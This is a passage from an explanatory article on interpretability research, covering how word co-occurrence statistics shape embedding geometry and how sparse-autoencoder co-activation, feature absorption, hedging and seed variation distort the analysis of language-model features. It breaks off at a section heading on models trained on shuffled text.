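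An embedding with two dimensions therefore separates animals from plants but not "bird" from "fish". It gives "bird" and "fish" the same vector, (0.63, 0.55), and gives "flower" and "tree" the vector (0.63, −0.55). With all four dimensions, "bird" becomes (0.63, 0.55, 0.55, 0) and "fish" becomes (0.63, 0.55, −0.55, 0), and the dot products reproduce the table exactly.

If we subtract the mean of the two plant vectors from the mean of the two animal vectors, we get (0, 1.10, 0, 0), which we would reasonably call an animal direction, even though the word "animal" isn't in this vocabulary. This direction comes entirely from "bird" and "fish" co-occurring more with each other than with "flower" and "tree".

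The two smallest eigenvalues are equal, so any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. A computer might therefore return a direction that separates bird and flower from fish and tree, which has no sensible label but fits the counts just as well.

### Taxonomies

Nava and Wyart extend this reasoning to whole taxonomies. They use WordNet, a database that links nouns to more general ones, so that "owl" leads to "bird", then "animal", then "organism". They mainly assume that, once we correct for word frequency, co-occurrence depends only on the number of steps between two words in the tree, plus noise that they leave out of the proofs. They also assume that M* is positive and falls with every step. In the basic version, every word above the bottom level has exactly two children, and the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce M* in full.

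In Wikipedia, M* falls roughly exponentially with distance on average:

M* ≈ 1.967 · e^(−1.235 × steps)

This gives about 0.57 for a word and its parent, 0.17 for siblings such as "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart.

One of their two theorems shows that each eigenvector can take one of two forms. It may have the same value for all words at the same level, so it does not distinguish between branches. Or it may correspond to a single branching point, with opposite values on the two sides and zero everywhere else. These forms follow from the tree's symmetry. For example, swapping the two branches below "organism" leaves every distance in the tree unchanged. A word outside a branching point is equally far from matching words on the point's two sides, so their contributions cancel.

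The other theorem orders the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector that is positive for every word. Among the branch contrasts, the leading eigenvalue never decreases as the subtree below the branching point gets taller, so broad distinctions come before fine ones. With the fitted curve, a seven-word tree (organism, animal, plant, bird, fish, flower and tree) has an eigenvalue of about 2.7 for animals against plants and 1.8 for bird against fish.

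To test the theory, the researchers counted co-occurrences in English Wikipedia within a 16-word window, giving closer pairs more weight. They kept 11,735 nouns that had a clear WordNet sense and were single tokens for Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They computed their "word2vec" vectors from the top 2,048 eigenvectors of M*, without training word2vec. They then sampled 15-word trees with three levels of branching, up to 5,000 for each of the 21 top words that had enough descendants.

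For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the top k theoretical eigenvectors with the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the real word vectors' dot products. Comparing whole spaces avoids having to match individual eigenvectors, which aren't unique when eigenvalues are equal. The overlap is 1 for identical spaces and k/15 on average for random ones. For the word2vec vectors, the overlap was well above that from shuffling words across the vocabulary, and also higher than in a stricter control that shuffled words only within each tree.

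The same held for Gemma's unembeddings, its output vectors for tokens. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 top words qualified, and the alignment exceeded the stricter control for most of them.

The evidence is much thinner for the model's internal activations. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was above the controls but much weaker. Each prompt was a single word, so the test provides little evidence about how context changes a word's position. The theory does well on unembeddings, where we would most expect it to. They are fixed vectors that don't depend on context, which makes them the part of a language model most like a word embedding. The study also excluded ambiguous words, tested only shallow trees, and gave each noun a single parent even where WordNet lists several.

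### Orthogonal refinements

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe, Yibo Jiang and Victor Veitch offered a different explanation of hierarchical geometry in 2025. They started from the idea that steering a model along a concept direction from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that it is an animal. As Nava and Wyart explain, this suggests that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that narrows "animal" to "bird". The measure is the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference vector (child minus parent), which should be close to zero for true parent–child pairs.

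The four-word example has the same property. If we represent "animal" by the mean of "bird" and "fish", its vector is (0.63, 0.55, 0, 0). Subtracting it from "bird" leaves (0, 0, 0.55, 0), which is perpendicular to the "animal" vector. If we instead use the mean of the two plants as the parent, the cosine between the parent and its difference from "bird" is about −0.59. Nobody designed this embedding so that its concepts could be steered independently. The perpendicularity requires very little structure in this small case, because the mean of any two vectors of equal length is perpendicular to the difference between them.

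Nava and Wyart ran the test on Gemma's unembeddings and on artificial embeddings built from the fitted curve. In both, the cosines were close to zero for true parents and well away from zero for shuffled ones, though the artificial embeddings had more spread. The artificial refinements were not exactly perpendicular even without noise. Word statistics may therefore predict small departures from 90 degrees in a real model, which would be imperfections under Park and colleagues' account.

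### Analogies, circles and maps

In word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves that such analogies hold, up to explicit error terms, in embeddings that factorise PMI. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive them from a simple model of text in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently.

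Suppose each attribute that two words share multiplies their co-occurrence rate by 1.5, and each attribute in which they differ multiplies it by 0.5. "King" and "man" share gender but differ in royalty, so they co-occur at 0.75 times the chance rate. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Apart from a constant, the PMI embedding therefore has one axis for gender and one for royalty. Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves only a step along the royalty axis, and adding that step to "woman" gives "queen" exactly. Without the logarithm, the co-occurrence table has another eigenvector for the combination of gender and royalty. If the embedding is large enough to include it, the analogy is no longer exact.

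On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, embeddings from Wikipedia co-occurrence counts did better with the logarithm than without it, as the model predicts. Erasing the counts for the pairs that illustrate the analogies, such as "king" with "queen", barely reduced accuracy. The gender axis depends on how "king" and "queen" co-occur with the whole vocabulary, so their count with each other hardly matters. In a version of the model with eight attributes and 256 words, this erasure can shift the eigenvalues by on the order of 16, while the attribute eigenvalues are on the order of 256.

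Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply the same approach to concepts that vary continuously. They assume that how often two such words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them. March and May would then co-occur as often, relative to chance, as August and October, because both pairs are two months apart. In a simple example with four seasons, M* could be 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones.

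| Pattern | winter | spring | summer | autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

If we plot the seasons using the two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9, they sit at four equally spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. The three values of M* are the same as in the animal example, but the seasons form a circle because each has two close neighbours, while each animal or plant had one close partner.

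For the twelve months, the same calculation gives pairs of sine and cosine waves, and the slowest pair traces a circle. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve with ripples from the faster waves. The leading patterns for American states vary slowly across the map, so a linear probe can recover their approximate coordinates. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in Wikipedia embeddings and in language models.

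The circle of months also remained when the researchers removed every co-occurrence between two months. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur at particular times of year, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. Number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. The researchers left "May" out of this test because it is also a verb. In a language model, prompts that made the meaning of "May" clear produced a rounder circle in later layers. Their theory doesn't cover this effect of context.

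A single direction also cannot fully describe concepts arranged in a circle, such as the seasons. The difference of means between winter texts and summer texts runs along only one diameter of the circle. Spring and autumn both project onto the middle of that diameter, although they are as far from each other as winter is from summer.

### Training on the next token

Language models train on predicting each token from the ordered text before it, not on pair counts, which ignore word order. We therefore need a reason to expect this training to produce similar geometry.

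Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyze a table with a row for every word and a column for every preceding context in the training data. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's mean from its entries. Their analysis indicates that training drives the model's word and context vectors toward the singular vectors of the resulting table. Singular vectors play the role of eigenvectors when rows and columns stand for different things. In a related setting with a squared error, the model also learns the patterns with the largest singular values fastest.

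The toy corpus has sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", followed by a plant or an animal. The leading pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. Broad distinctions come before fine ones here too, although the analysis uses ordered contexts instead of pair counts.

Word order matters in this table because "the dog bites the" and "the man bites the" have separate columns. But the theory captures a difference in order only where it changes what can come next. If exactly the same words follow both contexts, their columns are identical, and so are their context vectors.

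The theory's main simplification is that each context can have any vector, as if the transformer's layers placed no limits on it. The theory therefore doesn't explain how a model computes these vectors or what it does with a context it hasn't seen. The detailed results also depend on having at least as many dimensions as words, but Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens.

A further question is whether a concept will have the same direction in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study networks that learn two concepts, such as shape and colour. They compare the vector from circle to square among red objects with the same vector among blue ones. In their basic model, a two-layer linear network, the cosine between these vectors at the end of training is

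α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

ν measures how strongly shape and colour interact, relative to the effect of shape alone. ν_x is its value in the inputs, and ν_y is its value in the outputs the network must produce. If ν_x is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.04, α is about 0.82. If either is zero, the two directions become parallel. This resembles the condition in Korchinski and colleagues' model, where analogies are exact because attributes act independently. The formula also suggests that a concept's direction will vary between contexts when its effects do. The network learns from labelled examples, so applying the formula to a language model would be a guess.

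### Word statistics and mechanisms

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry of word embeddings "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". That the geometry follows from word statistics doesn't show that a language model has no mechanism for the concept, because where a representation comes from is a separate question from what the model does with it. Everything a language model learns in pre-training comes from text, so a circuit that works out whether something is an animal would also be a product of text statistics.

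Karkada and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, citing studies in which language models use circular representations for sums such as "five months after November" and curved ones to decide when to start a new line. Word statistics may explain the shape of these representations even though later layers compute with them.

There is some direct evidence for hierarchies too. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the intermediate layers of four models. They estimated linear maps between the activations of a child, such as "Osaka", and those of its parent, "Japan". From each map they derived a direction for each parent, and they used these directions to edit activations. For example, in the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the activations for "Paris"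 and added the one for Germany. They counted an edit as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the subject area, and 35% to 67% of edits succeeded. Directions made by averaging the activations of each parent's children identified 29% to 47% of parents, and with them, 5% to 42% of edits succeeded. The first set of directions therefore contains information about how the model gets from child to parent that averaging misses.

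There are two reasons for caution. The maps come from measuring how small changes to the child's activation affect later layers, so we would expect directions derived from them to influence the output. The results also vary a lot. In Qwen3 14B, only 12% of edits for organisms succeeded on a set of examples common to all four models. Still, the experiments show that changes along these directions can alter a model's predictions about a hierarchy, which we couldn't have learned from the angles between its unembeddings.

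The statistical explanation is less secure for language models than for word embeddings. Nava and Wyart show that pair counts are enough to produce a similar geometry, but a language model could develop it in another way. The experiments that erased co-occurrences all used word embeddings. A stronger test would be to train language models on altered text and check whether their geometry changes as predicted.

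Finding a concept's geometry in a language model is weak evidence that the model has a mechanism for using it, because the same geometry can appear without one. Word embeddings contain an animal direction and a circle of months, but they have no later layers that could use either. The same caution applies when a probe recovers the latitude and longitude of cities from a language model, since a probe on word embeddings can also do this to some extent. A researcher who wants to attribute such a result to the model's own computation should at least show that it goes beyond what word embeddings trained on similar text provide.

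Co-occurrence is also a reason to label directions carefully. The months form a circle partly because they appear near seasonal words like "ski" and "beach", so a direction that separates December from July may also separate skiing from swimming. The co-occurrence counts support only the broad claim that this direction follows the seasons, not the narrower label "month of the year".

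## What co-activation groups, merges and splits

Co-activation counts, unlike word counts from a corpus, come from inside a network, usually from the latents of an SAE. Latents that are often active together form groups that people can interpret, and editing some of these groups changes a model's answers in predictable ways. But the latents an SAE learns depend on which features occur together in its training data, so co-occurrence has already shaped the units being counted.

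### Building a co-activation graph

To build a co-activation graph, researchers count how often each pair of latents is active on the same token or in the same block of tokens. They correct for how often each latent is active overall and link the pairs that score highly. Groups of linked latents are called clusters.

The correction is needed because a latent that is active on half of all tokens co-occurs with nearly every other latent. Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 tokens, latents A, B and D are each active on 100 tokens and latent C is active on 5,000. A is active together with B on 50 tokens, with C on 50 and with D on none.

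| Pair | Tokens with both | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Overlap | Simple matching | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| A and C | 50 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A and D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.01 |

Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens with both latents by the number with at least one. The overlap coefficient divides it by the count of the rarer latent, so it cannot distinguish B from C. Simple matching is the share of tokens on which the two latents are both active or both inactive, which is high for any two rare latents, even if they never meet. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

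φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n_A · n_notA · n_B · n_notB)

Here n₁₁ is the number of tokens on which both latents are active, n₀₀ the number on which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers on which only one is. Of the four measures, only phi is always zero when two latents co-occur at chance level. Jaccard similarity only partly corrects for chance, since two unrelated latents that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33, the same as A and B.

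Which latents co-activation groups together also depends on the unit of text used. A latent that activates only on "Monday" and one that activates only on "Friday" are never active on the same token, but they may often be active in the same document.

### Clusters within a layer

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of latents were active on the same token in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, linked pairs that scored above a cut-off, and adjusted the cut-off until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents had no links. Many pairs were active together less often than chance would predict, and a smaller number more often.

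One cluster in Gemma responds to the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent is active in every case, and others distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". Phrases between "some of" and "all of" in meaning, such as "most of", activate both of those latents. The "some of" latent is stronger for "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger for "almost all of". A signature ignores activation strength, so it would not distinguish these two phrases.

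Looking at a cluster can also correct the label of a single latent. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, seven latents each respond to one day of the week. An eighth looks like a second "Tuesday" latent on its own, but in the cluster we can see that it is active alongside each of the other seven when the token for the day has no space before it.

A third cluster covers the senses of "how". Several of its latents are active together on phrases such as "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this overlap may reflect the model's uncertainty between the two readings. They found these examples by looking through clusters for interpretable ones. The evidence also shows only that the latents are active together, which could happen even if later layers did not use them.

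The clusters become fewer and smaller as the SAE's dictionary gets larger. An SAE with a small dictionary may have separate latents for "red" and "circle" where one with a larger dictionary has a single latent for "red circle". A cluster may therefore reflect the size of the dictionary rather than how the model combines concepts, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge.

Co-activation also fails to group some latents that seem to belong together. A cluster for number words in Gemma covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". The latent that responds most to "one" is the closest of all to the direction of a linear probe for number words, but it rarely activates with the others.

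Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for much larger groups. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and counted two latents from its layer 12 as co-occurring if both were active in the same 256-token block. They applied spectral clustering, which divides a graph into a chosen number of groups while keeping strongly linked items together. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose latents split mainly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

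Latents in the same group also tended to have similar directions. The groups matched clusters based only on the directions' cosine similarity, and the match was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. A classifier could also predict a latent's group from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions. Phi gave the closest correspondence of the five measures tested. These figures rule out chance, but with about 16,000 latents, even a modest relationship would be highly statistically significant.

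Co-activation within blocks of 256 tokens mostly groups latents by the kind of document they occur in. A latent for closing brackets and one for the word "theorem" could share a group without having related meanings. Li and colleagues leave open why latents in the same group tend to have similar directions. Word statistics may partly explain this, as they do for word embeddings, since words used in code co-occur mostly with one another.

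### Modules across layers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped latents from different layers of Gemma 2 2B and tested the groups by intervention. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then asked for a relation of a concept, such as the capital of China. In each layer, they kept the five most active latents on each token. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped latents active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus and treated each remaining connected group as a module.

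A high correlation within one short prompt is weak evidence of shared meaning. If two latents are each active only on the token "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent. The evidence for the modules comes from two later steps. For countries and translations, the researchers kept only the latents that recurred across prompts, such as those shared by questions about China's capital, currency and language. Then, on differently worded prompts, they set the latents in one module to zero and raised those in another. When they replaced the China module with the Nigeria module and asked for China's language, the model answered "English", Nigeria's official language.

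| Task | Replacing the concept | Replacing the relation | Replacing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The percentages measure how often the model gave the answer that fitted the new module. On country facts, changing only the most influential latent for each concept and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so using whole groups does improve the results. But changing a whole group is also a larger intervention than changing one latent. A stricter control would change an equally large group of influential latents chosen without using co-activation.

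The method failed completely when the new relation was "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" and the verb stayed the same. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads handle these relations, which would fit the earlier findings on function vectors. The verb modules were also not specific to verbs, since removing them cut accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%.

Automatic descriptions of latents were a poor guide to the modules. No module from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose description mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included latents with descriptions about Scotland. The researchers therefore selected modules partly by hand, guided by the effects of removing them. This favours modules that steer well, so automatic selection might have lower success rates.

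### Features that always occur together

All these graphs treat the latents as given, but only the demand for sparsity selects an SAE's dictionary over the alternatives. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that if the activations are Az, where A holds the directions and z their strengths, they also equal (AM)(M⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix M, so the dictionary AM fits them just as well. The demand for sparsity can select the wrong dictionary.

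Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, each of length one, and that both are present at strength a whenever either is. The activation is a·d₁ + a·d₂. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- With one latent for each feature, both latents have the value a, and the sum of latent values is 2a.
- With one merged latent, whose direction is (d₁ + d₂)/√2, the value is √2·a, or about 1.41a.

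The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the loss differs only in the penalty on latent values, which is about 29% lower for the merged latent. This assumes that every decoder direction has length one, as is standard in training; otherwise an SAE could reduce the penalty by lengthening its directions. An SAE that keeps the K largest values also does better with the merged latent, which uses one of the K places instead of two.

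If the two features' strengths vary separately, one direction is no longer enough to represent both. For example, strengths of 3 and 1 on one text and 1 and 3 on another give activations that point in different directions. A count of which features are active leaves out their strengths, so it still could not separate the two.

Merging features can increase sparsity even when they don't always occur together. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, and every text describes a red or blue square or circle. An SAE with four latents could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active on each text, or the four combinations, with one active. The combinations are sparser, so the SAE will tend to learn latents such as "red square" even if later layers use colour and shape independently.

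This bias has limits. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 latents if each combination gets its own, but only 20 if each colour and each shape does. If three colours and three shapes are active in a text, and every pairing of them occurs, the combined dictionary has nine active latents and the separate one has six. An SAE may therefore recover separate features in some cases. But the model's later layers may use the features in the less sparse dictionary.

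*PolySAE* (2026) points out that an SAE can represent "Starbucks" with a dedicated latent, which hides its parts, or with separate latents for "star" and "coffee", which would activate the same way if the two ideas merely occurred together. It proposes adding interaction terms between latents to the decoder.

### Splitting and absorption

As an SAE gets wider, a general latent often splits into more specific ones. For example, a latent for mathematics may be replaced by latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent in Gemma 2 2B for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splits like this do little harm, because a person can find both latents and combine them.

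Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short", again perpendicular and of length one, with every feature at strength a. (For simplicity, "sand" has no direction of its own.)

| Token | Activation | Penalty with latents g and s | Penalty with latents g and (g + s)/√2 |
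|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | a·g | a | a |
| "short" | a·g + a·s | 2a | 1.41a |

With the second dictionary, the "short" latent already includes "starts with S", so the SAE can use one fewer active latent on "short" by leaving the general latent inactive. The general latent can do this by measuring g − s, which equals a on "sand" and zero on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect. The general latent looks like a clean detector of words that start with S, but it misses "short", and its most active examples don't show this exception.

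In coordinates where g = (1, 0) and s = (0, 1), the second dictionary's directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), ignoring length. These were the correct directions in the cat example, so the same dictionary can be right for one model and wrong for another.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a small simulation with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent stopped responding to inputs that contained both, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of the two features. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

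The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma. One latent identified tokens that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine similarity with a probe for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe direction. Setting this latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent before setting it to zero, which is good evidence that the latent had absorbed the "starts with S" feature.

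Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested from three model families, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure is deliberately strict because it counts a case only if the general latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. It also doesn't work in the last layers, where the model has already copied the letter's identity to another token. First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every token, but the results don't show how common absorption is for concepts such as deception.

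Even when one feature always occurs with another, a co-activation graph may show no link between them. If "short" always implies "starts with S" and the SAE absorbs the general feature into the "short" latent, the two latents are never active together, so the graph doesn't link them. If two features always coincide and the SAE merges them into one latent, the graph has only one node for both.

### Hedging

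The pressure for sparsity causes absorption. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different distortion, caused by the pressure to reconstruct. If an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, and the features are correlated, the SAE mixes parts of them into one latent.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose feature 1 occurs in 2% of texts and feature 2 in 1%, always together with feature 1. Their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have strength 1 when present, and the SAE has only one latent, with no offset and no sparsity penalty. The best direction is the leading eigenvector of the average of xxᵀ, where x is the activation:

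average of xxᵀ = 0.01 × [2 1; 1 1]

The semicolon separates the matrix's two rows. The leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.62), which is 32 degrees away from feature 1. Using this direction instead of feature 1's makes the reconstruction slightly worse when feature 1 occurs alone but much better when both features occur, and it reduces the total squared error by about 62%. If each feature kept the same rate but occurred independently of the other, the best direction would be only about one degree away from feature 1.

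A latent like this is active on every text that contains feature 1, so its examples might all support the label "feature 1". But its direction also contains feature 2, so steering with it would add some of feature 2 too.

Chanin and colleagues argue that both conditions for hedging almost certainly hold for SAEs trained on language models, and suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods. Hedging is worse in narrow SAEs, but absorption is more common in wide ones, so changing the width may only replace one distortion with the other.

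### Different random seeds

If SAEs recovered a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn nearly the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the initial weights. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

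Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared across seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

Agreement was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the sum of the latent values than for those that keep only the K largest values. Earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs had found agreement above 90%. Longer training increased agreement, and a larger dictionary reduced it.

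Unshared latents can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Each training run may find a different selection of real features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

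A latent that appears with every seed may still not be real, because all the runs use the same objective and data and could produce the same merged or absorbed latent. Testing co-activation clusters with new seeds is still worthwhile, because it shows which clusters survive when many of the individual latents change. Seeds may also affect links across layers. Google DeepMind used the same seed for all the SAEs in the collection that Deng and colleagues used, which could make latents in neighbouring layers correspond more closely than they otherwise would.

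### Structure in the data or in the model

Even a perfectly stable dictionary might describe the data rather than the model. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and y equals x² in every example. The network may process x and y independently, but its activations will still lie along a curve. An SAE could learn a latent for each short stretch of that curve, and people could give those latents sensible labels, even though the network doesn't use the curve.

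A network's own computation can also create unused structure. For example, a layer might use ten neurons to approximate x² from x, and the next layer might take a weighted sum of their outputs. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of outputs then affects the result. Nothing in SAE training favors that direction, because the training uses the activations but not the weights that the next layer applies to them.

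Changing an SAE latent and watching the output identifies latents that have no effect, but it doesn't establish that a latent matches a direction the model uses. A latent that only lies close to such a direction will have a similar effect on the output.

They can also reply that a match isn't always necessary. If an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle", we can add up their effects to learn how the model responds to red things, even if the model itself has a feature for "red". This is reasonable for finding out what information the activations carry, but it doesn't support the claim that "red square" is a feature of the model. The neurons also carry all of that information, and few people would call each neuron a concept.

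A third reply is to train on more than one layer. A transcoder, for example, learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its latents have to reflect something about the layer's computation. This should help in some cases, but if a layer only rotates its input, the curve keeps its shape, and a transcoder could learn the same meaningless stretches of it.

### What interventions and varied data add

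Interventions can produce activations that never occur in the data. In the example of the curve, a researcher can change x while holding y fixed. If the output responds as though x and y were unrelated, the network does not use the curve. If two features always occur together, adding d₁ and d₂ separately can show that the later layers respond only to d₁. Adding the merged latent would also change the output, wrongly suggesting that both directions matter.

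The SAE supplies only the merged direction, so the researcher has to get d₁ from another source, such as labelled examples or the gradient of the output. The gradient points along d₁ if the later layers use only the component along d₁ and use it linearly. An activation that never occurs naturally may also produce a response that has little to do with how the model normally works.

Varying the data is a less artificial way to separate features. If a company's name always appears next to a legal disclaimer in the training text, an SAE may merge the two. If the latent measures activity along its own direction, a text with only the name would activate it at half its usual strength, and the reconstruction would include half of the disclaimer feature even though the text has no disclaimer. A latent may therefore be a mixture if its activity is unusually weak and the reconstruction error is large.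 New texts can also expose instability. Bolik and colleagues modified phrases and found that the active latents changed in ways that didn't match the change in meaning.

New text can separate one feature from another only if the first can occur without the second. A company's name can appear without a disclaimer, but the word "short" always starts with S. In cases like "short", researchers have to intervene on the activations, as Chanin and colleagues did when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent.

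## Why sums and counts lose word order

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" use the same three words to describe different events. If c, h and d are fixed vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", then

c + h + d = d + h + c

so both sentences have the same sum. They also have the same co-occurrence counts, because each of the pairs cats–chase, cats–dogs and chase–dogs occurs once in both. Anything we compute from the sum or the counts alone starts from identical inputs, so it gives identical results, however sophisticated the computation is. The same goes for averages, maxima and unions of sets, none of which depends on order.

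### How far the argument reaches

The argument that sums and counts lose word order assumes that each word contributes the same thing wherever it appears, and that the method combines these contributions in a way that ignores order. If either assumption fails, the result can still carry some information about word order.

Ordered counts violate the second condition. If we count "cats" directly before "chase" separately from "chase" directly before "cats", the two sentences have different counts. An n-gram is a run of n adjacent words or tokens. Counts of n-grams keep the order within each run, but not always the order of the whole sentence. "The cat chased the dog near the horse" and "The dog near the cat chased the horse" contain the same seven pairs of adjacent words, but the cat chases in the first and the dog chases in the second. Counts of three-word runs differ between these two sentences,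 but longer sentences with different word orders can have the same three-word counts.

Contextual activations don't meet the first condition, because "dogs" has a different activation after "cats chase" than at the start of a sentence. So the sum of a sentence's activations can depend on word order, as it can in a code that gives "dogs" one vector as subject and another as object.

However, it isn't enough for each activation to record its token's position. Many transformers add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. With position vectors p₁, p₂ and p₃, the two sums are

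(c + p₁) + (h + p₂) + (d + p₃) = (d + p₁) + (h + p₂) + (c + p₃)

Every token's vector encodes its position, but you can't tell from the sum of the vectors which word was where. The sum preserves word order only if the model's layers combine word and position in some way other than addition.

### Where the order goes missing

If an analysis gives the same result for both sentences, the model may never have encoded the order. Alternatively, the method may have discarded it, for example by averaging over tokens, taking the set of active latents or counting pairs. Or the order may survive in latents that the analyst has not connected with one another. Pairs of sentences that differ only in a swap of two nouns can help distinguish these explanations.

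We can test whether the model encodes the order by asking it who is being chased. If it answers differently for the two sentences, some of its activations must differ, because the answer is computed from them. To locate the information, we can train a probe on one layer's activations to predict which noun does the chasing, then test it on nouns it wasn't trained on. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the model may encode order in a form the probe can't detect.

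We can test whether the method discards word order by running the same probe before and after the step we suspect. If the probe scores 95% on the activations of individual tokens and 50% on their average, the averaging removed the information the probe was using.

In the remaining case, which is easy to mistake for the other two, the latents encode word order but their labels omit it. For example, an SAE may have one latent for "dogs" directly after "chase" and another for "dogs" at the start of a sentence, while an automatic labelling system labels both "dogs". We can find such latents by listing those whose activity changes when we swap the nouns. We can then repeat this with foxes, hens and other nouns, and check whether a single rule relates the latents in all these cases. If a classifier trained on the latents works only for nouns in its training data, while a probe trained on the activations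 also works for new ones, the SAE has probably split a general distinction across many specific latents.

Swapped pairs test for word order better than ordinary text does, because the order of ordinary text can often be guessed from the words alone. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to guess the most likely order of a jumbled sentence. Jumbling the input lowered scores on nearly all the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks, but the loss was small or absent when the language model reordered the words first. Similarly, a system given only {dogs, chase, cats} can guess that the dogs are chasing, and it will usually be right. If a test set contains both orders of every sentence, a system given only the words must give the same answer to both members of a pair, so it gets one of them right and scores exactly 50%.

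### Models trained on shuffled text

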